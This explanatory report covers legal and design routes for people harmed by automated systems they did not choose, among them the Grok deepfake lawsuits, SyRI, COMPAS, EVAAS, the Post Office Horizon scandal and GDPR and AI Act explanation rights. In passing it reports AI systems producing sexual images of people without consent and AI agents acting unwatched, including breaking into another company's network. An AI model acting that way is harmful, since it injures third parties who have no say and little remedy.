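# How bystanders harmed by automated systems can contest or halt them

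## Who counts as a bystander, and what can they ask for?

Governments, employers and companies use automated systems to score people, produce pictures and text, and steer machines. Some of these systems are simple programs that compare databases, while others run on large AI models. The person a system harms is often not the one who bought it or turned it on. Companies write user agreements and staff help desks for customers, so an outsider seeking a remedy must rely on appeals, lawsuits, regulators and public protest, most of which are much older than the technology.

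The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to analyze the personal data of social security claimants and predict who was likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. It refused to reveal how the program used the data. According to the policy institute Chatham House, this made it extremely difficult for claimants to challenge their risk scores or decisions to investigate them.

In the United States, a woman suing under the name South Carolina Roe learned in February 2026 that police had arrested her father on charges related to child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Grok also runs inside X, Musk's social network, but KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) notes that nobody alleges she uses X.

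In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres.

In this report, a bystander is a person or group affected by an automated system that they did not choose, buy or operate.

The Dutch claimants count as bystanders only in a loose sense, since they had applied to the state for money and knew who was handling the application. But they had not asked to be scored for fraud, and they could not apply for the benefit elsewhere. Workers are in much the same position. The school district in Houston, Texas, used an algorithm called EVAAS to measure how effective its teachers were, with the aim of dismissing the weak ones. The teachers had agreed to teach but had no say in the formula, and a US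 federal court found in 2017 that they had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct. The case then settled, and the district stopped using the system.

Houston also shows why it helps to distinguish a system's operator from its developer. The operator, here the school district, puts the system to use, and the developer, here a private company, builds it. Sometimes one firm is both, as Cruise was. A user, such as the father in the Grok case, may be neither.

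### Decisions, collisions and crowds

A benefits claimant is a decision subject, meaning a bystander about whom a system makes or shapes a decision. Decision subjects often have something specific to contest, such as a refusal, a debt notice or a dismissal. Many also have a file in their name, though they may not know what is in it.

The pedestrian and the woman in the picture have no decision to appeal, because what harmed them was a machine's movement or a program's output. A business can be in the same position, for instance when another company's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into its network. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, identified 30 items in its corpus with clearly visible effects on third parties, but these people rarely got notice, a way to identify the action, or a way to challenge it. According to the paper, the person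 who gives an agent permission is often not the person who needs the remedy.

A system can also affect a group without singling out any member. When South Wales Police tried out live face recognition at public events, the software compared everyone who passed the cameras with a list of wanted faces and immediately deleted the images that did not match. Most of those people received no score or letter and suffered no loss that they could easily value in money. SyRI also affected groups, because the Dutch government used it only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. A resident there belonged to a targeted group from the start and became a decision subject once officials acted on a score. Groups like these have the most trouble with standing, the legal requirement that a claimant have enough at stake to bring a case.

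### Contest, halt, redress

Bystanders may want any of three things. Contesting means challenging a particular decision or output to get it reversed. Halting means stopping or suspending the system itself, either entirely or for some uses. Redress means compensation, correction or other repair after harm. These overlap somewhat, since correcting a false record both reverses an output and repairs a harm, but a bystander can win one without the others.

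Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexual images that Grok had made of her. Getting those images removed would be a successful contest. But she says the platform at one point promised not to allow anyone to use or alter images of her without her consent, and degrading fakes kept appearing anyway, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Her lawsuit therefore asks for more than removal. According to the news agency UNB, she is seeking damages, which is redress, and, separately, court orders to stop further fake images of her, which is a partial halt.

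She could win the damages even if Grok ran unchanged throughout the case. A federal judge refused her an immediate order that January but told the company to explain why she should not have one, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). The order she sought would have protected only her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, wants changes that would cover other victims on every Grok platform, but says in Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* that it is not easy to "compel that kind of product change in a lawsuit".

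Halting a system may not compensate the people it affected, and the halt may not last. In 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, and the government did not appeal. The ruling ended the program but did not compensate any claimant. The South Wales police also stopped their face recognition trial in 2020 after a court ruling, but they have since resumed using the technology for certain purposes.

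What a claimant wants can also grow during a dispute, from having one letter withdrawn to scrapping the whole program. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of public disputes over AI systems, found that the people directly harmed usually start the challenge, often over one unfair decision. The dispute then tends to spread to the rule or variable behind the decision, whether such a system belongs in that setting at all, and the institution that bought it.

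*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a sensible test for a working appeal: the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, gets a prompt, impartial review, and receives an explanation and a remedy. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model where the reasoning depends on it. But an appeal could pass most of that test and still leave the same error in place for the next claimant. The paper therefore proposes connecting appeals to policy changes, for example through regular reviews of recurring complaints.

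### What it means to have no contract

People who use an online system have usually agreed, at least on paper, to its terms of service. Someone who never signed up has no account, and so usually has no appeal button, no access to customer support and no subscription to cancel in protest. They generally cannot sue the company for breaking a promise it made to its users. Unless the law or the company provides a channel for outsiders, they may have no way to complain.

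But the terms also contain many of the company's defences. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, a liability waiver limits what the company has to pay, and a forum clause fixes where a user may sue. These clauses do not normally bind a non-user, because in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, a contract generally cannot impose burdens on someone who never agreed to it. One exception is that a US court may hold a non-user to an arbitration clause if the non-user's own claim relies on the contract that contains it.

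The Grok lawsuits show why it can matter whether the injured person uses the service. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas. Three of the four plaintiffs in a California case use X, but the fourth, Roe, does not. KQED reports that xAI argued the three users had clicked a "Got it" button on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future revisions. This dispute does not apply to Roe. The judge has since declined to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, though refusing a transfer does not necessarily mean the terms were invalid.

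St. Clair had an X account, and xAI countersued her in Texas under X's terms, as the law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026), which follows several such disputes. She told Fortune (2026) that the terms do not apply because she is suing over images made of her without her consent, not over her own use of the platform. That seems to describe the injury correctly, but it may not defeat the clause. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to delay the transfer to Texas of what appears to be her case, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). Ars Technica raised a worse possibility, that a victim who asks Grok to delete the pictures may become subject to its terms by doing so.

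The terms also do not always bind people who are plainly users. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a federal judge in California held in August 2026 that a Grok account holder had never agreed to xAI's forum clauses, because the sign-up page did not display them conspicuously enough. Another California ruling, in October, reached the same result on arbitration. A week earlier, a New York court had enforced X's Texas clause against a user who had no lawyer and had clicked "Got it". In Goldman's account of these cases, much depends on how the screen is laid out.

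A bystander with an account also has privileges that the company can take away. St. Clair says that X removed her premium subscription and verification mark and stopped her from earning money there. The tools that come with an account may also protect a viewer who dislikes an image but not the person it depicts. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in California in November 2026 over Grok images that sexualised her and removed her hijab. She alleges, in a complaint that no court has yet tested, that after she reported the images the platform hid them from her but left them visible to everybody else (Bot Mutiny, *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026).

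Workers scored by software are only partly bystanders. They did not agree to the software, but they have a contract with its operator. That contract may give them a grievance procedure, and in the United States it often contains an arbitration clause.

### Suing a public body, suing a company

A public body needs legal authority for what it does, and a person with standing can ask a court to check that it acted lawfully. In this process, called judicial review, the court normally cancels an unlawful decision and sends the matter back to the agency rather than making the decision itself. It does not usually award money. In the United States, people can also invoke due process, as the Houston teachers did. This is the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes away something protected.

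English courts typically look at whether an official took the right factors into account. This test is awkward to apply to automated systems because, as Chatham House observes, AI relies on statistical inference rather than reasoning. Claimants can still win on more ordinary grounds. The South Wales police lost partly because they had not taken all reasonable steps to check whether the software they bought had a racial or gender bias, even though nobody had shown that it did.

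A private company generally does not have to give outsiders a hearing or explain its decisions to them. A bystander has to name a specific legal wrong. It may be a violation of a statute with a private right of action, which lets individuals sue as well as officials. Or it may be a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. The most familiar tort is negligence, or carelessness that causes harm. An injured pedestrian can sue a taxi company for negligence without having a contract with it. St. Clair is also relying on public nuisance, a tort that covers harm to the community, because it could support a broader order than a claim about her own images.

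Such an order is an injunction, a court's command to do something or stop doing it. A judge can also make an interim order before deciding the case; US courts call the main kind a preliminary injunction. For either kind of order, the judge will require more than proof of harm.

A class action is one lawsuit that covers many people with the same complaint. The California case with the four plaintiffs is still only a proposed class action, because a US judge has to approve the class first. Grouping claims matters because automated systems readily cause harm that is spread over many people. Chatham House judges that systems built on individual complaints deal with such harm less well than with serious harm to a few.

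Courts are slow, and many bystanders never reach one. In January 2024, Karine Gentelet wrote in *Needed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that AI regulation gave ordinary people few direct legal routes, if any. Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. California's attorney general and European authorities, for example, have opened investigations into Grok's sexual images. A single complaint to an official body can sometimes stop the use of a decision method. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal heard the case of one person whom a lender had refused credit, found the refusal discriminatory and banned the lender from using that method.

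Informal pressure can work faster than a formal procedure. xAI restricted Grok's image feature on 8 January 2026, within days of the flood of images and apparently without a court order. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) described growing scrutiny from governments around the world that month, so it is unclear how much the victims' complaints contributed.

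| Route | Who can use it | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the operator | Decision subjects, where the law or the operator offers an appeal; other bystanders only if the operator accepts complaints from outsiders | A reversed decision, a removed image or a corrected record; sometimes payment; rarely a halt |
| Regulator | Often anyone can complain, but the regulator usually chooses which cases to pursue | An investigation, a fine, an order to change or suspend the system; compensation only under some laws |
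| Court | A person or group with standing and a recognised legal claim | Reversal through judicial review, damages, or an injunction that halts some or all uses |
| Collective pressure | Anyone, including people with no legal claim, through unions, campaigns or the press | A withdrawn or altered system, or a new law; nothing that a bystander can enforce unless a law or agreement follows |

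## How can someone find out and prove what a system did to them?

To contest an automated decision, a person normally has to discover that a system was involved, learn the reasons for the decision, obtain the data and records behind it, and show that something went wrong. The operator or developer holds most of this information. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi knows what hit her, but someone a phone company turns away may never learn that another firm gave her a credit score.

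### Learning that a system was involved

In the European Union, people can start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law. Its duties fall mostly on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data, which is often the operator. Under Articles 13 and 14, controllers must tell people about certain automated decisions, even when the data came from somebody else. This should help bystanders, but the information may be in a privacy notice on the website of a company they have never dealt with.

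A person who suspects that an organisation is processing their personal data can also ask it. Article 15 entitles people to an answer and to a copy of the data. The organisation normally has a month to reply and cannot charge for the first copy.

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act creates a more direct duty. Operators of many high-risk systems will have to tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about those people. EU negotiators reset the start date for this duty in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the part of the Act containing the duty until 2 December 2027.

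The United States has no general equivalent. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender, insurer, employer or landlord who turns someone down because of a consumer report must tell them so and name the company that supplied the report. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are denied credit to the main reasons for the denial. Outside areas like these, people often learn about a system from a journalist, a public records request or somebody else's lawsuit.

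### Getting the reasons

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) supports those rights by entitling the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

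This wording seemed to leave a loophole for companies that produce scores but do not make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

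A German data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed, and the German court referred the question to the CJEU, which ruled in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have said it had not decided anything and the bank would not have known how the score worked.

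The ruling closes much of that gap, but it did not get OQ her loan. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring. A company can still argue that its clients' staff weigh a score alongside other evidence and often depart from it.

The second major case concerned how much an organisation has to explain. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the rating. The company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the company had already explained enough, although it had provided nothing new.

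CK went to court again. According to the explanation she had received, the company had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The explanation also indicated that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Vienna court's expert thought she needed the personal data used, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

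In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how, even if the system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The company also had to explain why the result it had reported to CK differed from the one that lost her the contract.

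The judgment helps people understand a decision more than it helps them check it. A formula may be useless to CK, but her expert would need it to recalculate the score. The CJEU also suggested that a credit company might satisfy the law by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. This indicates what a person could change to get a different decision, but it does not show that the original decision was right. Whether such explanations help people contest decisions is an empirical question. CK won her case in 2019, but more than five years later a court in Vienna still had to work out what information the company owed her.

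### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right is weakest when a human signs off on what the software recommends. Article 86 of the AI Act could help there, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if they are not fully automated. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

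The duty to explain applies to the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. These include systems used in employment, education, policing, migration, justice and access to essential services, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The duty falls on the operator, which the Act calls the deployer. An operator that bought its system may not know how it works, so *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers supply standardised information for operators to use in their explanations.

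In practice, the right to an explanation under Article 86 begins on 2 December 2027. An Austrian government consumer manual, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gives the original date of 2 August 2026, which the amending law did not formally change. But that law postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Until then, no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody has a duty to provide an explanation. The European Commission reached this conclusion in December 2025, when the delay was still a proposal, in a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the final law.

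Some people will probably wait longer. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the Act covers high-risk systems in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A benefits claimant assessed by an older system may therefore have no Article 86 right until 2030, and a job applicant assessed by an old, unchanged private system may never get one.

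### Who falls outside these rights

The largest group is probably people whose cases are also handled by a human. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt how effective the GDPR's right to an explanation can be, partly because the rules on automated decisions cover only those made "solely" by machine. An organization should not be able to escape these rules by having a token human approve every recommendation, but an outsider will struggle to prove that this is all the human did.

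Under the GDPR, pedestrians and women in fake images can ask for personal data about themselves, such as video footage, but there is no decision about them to explain. Someone in a crowd scanned by face recognition may find that the operator has deleted her image or cannot tell which one is hers. The GDPR protects only human beings, so it does not help a company whose network another firm's AI agent has broken into. Police mostly work under a separate EU directive, which allows them to withhold information to protect investigations. National laws can also restrict GDPR rights for other reasons.

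Article 86 excludes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded*. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules. These allow most fully automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, provided that people receive information and can seek human review. In the EU, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make it easier to refuse access requests that it regards as abusive, including those made for purposes other than data protection. That could hurt people who request their data to prepare a lawsuit. EU governments agreed their own position on the wider package in October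 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will now negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the current GDPR applies in the meantime.

### Getting the records from an American court

Two US cases show how differently courts can respond when a public body relies on a formula that a private company keeps secret.

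Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process because the developer would not reveal how it weighted the factors, so he could not check whether the scores were accurate.

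In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of risk scores from a program called COMPAS in his sentencing. He could see the scores and check the answers used to produce them, many of which came from him or from public records. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court allowed judges to keep using the program, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports to carry warnings, including that the method was secret, that the scores described groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about racial bias. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the ruling remains the leading Wisconsin authority.

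It's hard to see what a judge should do with such a warning, since it doesn't indicate how wrong the score may be or in which direction. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the Wisconsin justices, wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in deciding the case.

The Houston teachers did better in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district's lawyers conceded that teachers could not replicate their own EVAAS scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert could not replicate them either, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. The district did not check the scores itself, and it had told teachers that it could not correct one person's score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

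The federal judge let the teachers' claim that this denied them a fair procedure proceed, but he rejected their other constitutional claims. He did not order the developer to publish its formula, reasoning that if an agency's secret method is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secret alone. The case settled before a trial could test the claim, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

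Two differences seem to explain the results. Houston was prepared to end teachers' careers largely because of their scores, whereas Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence. Loomis could also at least check the information used to score him, while the teachers had shown, with an expert's help, that nobody outside the company could verify their scores.

The teachers' expert saw the code because the teachers had sued. During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant evidence, and trade secrets are not automatically exempt. The judge can issue a protective order, which limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. Typically only the lawyers and named experts get access, sometimes on a computer with no internet connection.

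Judges do not always grant access, even in criminal cases. In 2015, a California appeals court refused to let a murder defendant, Martell Chubbs, examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. The court found that he had not shown that he needed the code, which is especially difficult to show because a defendant may need to see the code before he can explain what is wrong with it. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court gave another defendant, Corey Pickett, access to the same program's code under a protective order.

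### The case for secrecy

Operators and developers have three main reasons for withholding information. Competitors could copy a formula that was expensive to develop. People could game the system if they knew what it looked for. Records that would help one person check a score may contain other people's data.

The first concern is legitimate, but it is mostly a reason not to publish a formula. A protective order lets an opposing expert examine the formula without giving it to a competitor. In the EU, under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was unlawful, because national law cannot decide the balance between access and secrecy in advance.

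Gaming is a more serious problem, particularly in fraud detection. The Dutch government defended SyRI by arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew the risk indicators. But people cannot change their date of birth, and some adjustments, such as paying bills on time, are welcome. An agency can also explain a decision to one person afterwards without publishing its full list of warning signs. Despite the government's concern, the court in The Hague found SyRI too opaque to justify its intrusion on private life.

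The privacy concern arose in CK's case because the expert's list would have included other people's scores. As with trade secrets, the CJEU ruled that the authority or court sees the data first and may release all or part of it. Removing names may also help, unless the remaining details identify someone.

These replies are fairly convincing, but they have drawbacks. If only a judge sees the secret material, the person affected cannot point out a mistake in it, and the judge may not have the expertise to notice. If an expert sees it, somebody has to pay the expert, and few people will do that over a €10 phone contract.

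### When the court presumes that the computer was right

Even with the records, a case can depend on who has to prove whether the system worked properly. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to show that a computer was reliable before using its output. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement burdensome and ineffective, and Parliament repealed it in 1999.

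A defendant can rebut the presumption that the system was reliable by producing some evidence of a fault. The prosecution must then prove that it was reliable. But that evidence usually belongs to the organisation that runs the system.

The Post Office, which the British government owns, introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches and used Horizon every day, but they had not chosen it and could not inspect it, so they were partly bystanders, like the scored teachers. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office often demanded that the subpostmaster cover it. The Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon.

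Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was one of them. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon. They did not get all of it, and the judge refused to stop the trial on that ground. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The evidence came out mainly through a joint civil case by about 550 subpostmasters. Fujitsu, the system's developer, kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, but most of it went to legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions of Misra and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in May 2024.

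How much the presumption contributed to this is debatable. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate and to disclose what it knew about Horizon, which would have been wrong under any rule of evidence. Many defendants also pleaded guilty, so no court examined the software in their cases. But the presumption made it easier to treat a figure on a screen as proof of missing money. The Court of Appeal said the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that no loss had occurred.

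Simply restoring the old rule would create problems, because prosecutors now use computer records in a great many cases. In 2021, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a compromise. The party relying on a system would first disclose its known bugs, changes and security audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. This seems sensible because it starts with documents that a well-run operator should already have. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, allowing courts in some compensation claims to presume that a product was defective.

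The UK Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025 on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested focusing on evidence that software generates and leaving out routine material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. The presumption was still in place when the consultation closed. The consultation covered only criminal trials, so a reform limited to its terms would not help someone like Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office sued in the civil courts over an apparent shortfall of about £26,000. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay that sum and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000.

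## What does research show about making automated decisions contestable?

A person can receive a full explanation of a decision and still be unable to show that it was wrong. Researchers in law, design and computer science have spent about a decade studying what else people need to contest a decision.

Contestability as a design goal grew out of a machine learning tool for assessing psychotherapists' work, which Tad Hirsch and colleagues described in *Designing Contestability* (2017). Because scores from such tools can affect someone's livelihood, they proposed that any system that evaluates people should include ways to challenge it. In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada applied "contestability by design" to the GDPR's right to human intervention, urging developers to plan for challenges throughout a system's life.

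In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban asked what a legal right to contest should contain. They classified such rights on two scales, from precise rules to open-ended standards and from procedure alone to procedure backed by substantive rights. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets cardholders dispute a charge, sets out detailed steps and defined grounds. The GDPR has neither for contesting an automated decision. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), Kars Alfrink and colleagues proposed a design framework that covers built-in safeguards, explanations, human review and tools for outside scrutiny.

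Several papers from 2026 ask a narrower question: what information would let one person overturn one decision?

### The smallest change that flips the answer

Much of the technical work concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to a person's data, by some chosen measure, that would have produced a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions. It takes little computation, and an operator can use it without revealing how the model works, since it only requires trying different inputs and recording the outputs.

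In an invented example, a household qualifies for a benefit if its monthly income is at most €1,000 plus €500 for each child. A mother of one earns €1,200, which is under her limit of €1,500. But her employer's report has entered the database twice, so the agency thinks she earns €2,400 and refuses her.

| Inputs | Income | Children | Income limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | €2,400 | 1 | €1,500 | Refused |
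| With a lower income | €1,500 | 1 | €1,500 | Approved |
| With more children | €2,400 | 3 | €2,500 | Approved |
| With the error corrected | €1,200 | 1 | €1,500 | Approved |

She would have qualified with €900 less income or with two more children. Which change is smaller depends on how d weighs income against children. If d treats €500 of income as equal to one child, the €900 counts as 1.8 children, which is less than two, so the agency would tell her about the income change. If d treats €400 as equal to one child, the €900 counts as 2.25 children, so the agency would tell her that she needed two more children.

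Recourse is what a person could change about themselves to get a different decision. For this woman, it would mean earning less, even though she already qualifies. To contest the refusal, she has to show that the agency recorded her income twice. The same rule, applied to the correct figure, will then approve her.

A counterfactual may help her discover the mistake, depending on what it mentions. If the agency writes that she would have qualified with an income of €1,500 or less, she can see that something is wrong, but if it mentions only children, she learns nothing useful. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make the same point about a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. They note that it would be much easier for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

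### Why an explanation is not yet evidence

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Refusing someone is "normatively" incorrect if she would have repaid. It is "epistemically" incorrect if her chance of repaying, given her true details, is above the bank's cutoff but the bank's model or data put it below. Even a perfect model would make some normative mistakes, because some people with a low chance of repaying do repay.

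Standard explanation methods don't establish either kind of mistake. One method, LIME, tests slightly altered versions of a case to estimate which way each fact pushed the result. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's chances of approval. This seems backwards and suggests that the model is wrong about some similar cases. But most models are wrong about some cases, and the bank may still be right about hers. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for facts sufficient to settle a decision. These limits apply even when the applicant's intuition about how lending should work is correct.

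They argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal by the operator's own standards. The simplest is evidence that the data was incorrect, as with the double-counted income. An operator that trusts its model has no good reason to reject its output once the data is corrected.

Overruling evidence is a relevant fact missing from the data the system used. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and a version history of her essay. The suspicion may have been reasonable given the essay alone but still wrong. This evidence is harder to use because the model has no input for the new fact, so the student has to persuade a human that it matters.

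The third kind, predictive multiplicity, arises because developers could often have trained many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If 70 out of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would accept her, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. That is a good reason to review her case, but it seems a weaker reason to reverse the decision, because it doesn't show that the bank's model is wrong, and most of the models agree with it.

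This approach holds operators to their own rules, so it offers little to someone who thinks the rule itself is unfair. In 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that graded them after the government cancelled exams. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) recalls their signs, which read "Your algorithm does not know me." The algorithm relied partly on the past results of each student's school, so a strong student at a weak school could have objected even if the data were accurate. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that explanations should also cover why an institution built and adopted a system. A student could use that information to challenge the decision to grade by school history.

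### What counterfactuals are good for

Counterfactuals are more useful for challenging discrimination. Huang and Grote think it may be enough to demand a review if an applicant can show that she would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else the same. They deliberately require less than Freiesleben and colleagues do. The evidence has to show a serious possibility of error, but needn't prove that the operator should reverse the decision.

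She probably won't receive that counterfactual, because advice about how to succeed next time covers things people can change, such as their savings or work experience, while evidence of discrimination usually involves traits they can't easily change, such as race or age. Testing one trait at a time may also miss discrimination. A black woman who was denied an interview might still be denied one if she were a white woman or a black man, but get one if she were a white man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of traits, and an operator that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can choose ones that don't reveal discrimination.

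A counterfactual can also reveal a pattern that does not fit the person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. However, he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to contest the prediction, but only if he or someone helping him knows enough medicine to make the connection.

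### Letting people test the system

As one remedy, Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let affected people choose a limited number of altered inputs to run through the model. Huang and Grote would add a case worker, because people may not realise which facts about themselves are relevant. They give the example of Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. He might not have thought to ask how the test affected his applications.

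*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the system, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their case. They would see the scores but not the code. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the employer requires 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference, but she would not automatically get the job.

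The employer might reply that a human reached the same conclusion independently. Stewart can answer that if the score influenced that person, the employer still has to explain why the score is so sensitive to a date, and if it didn't, why it uses the system at all.

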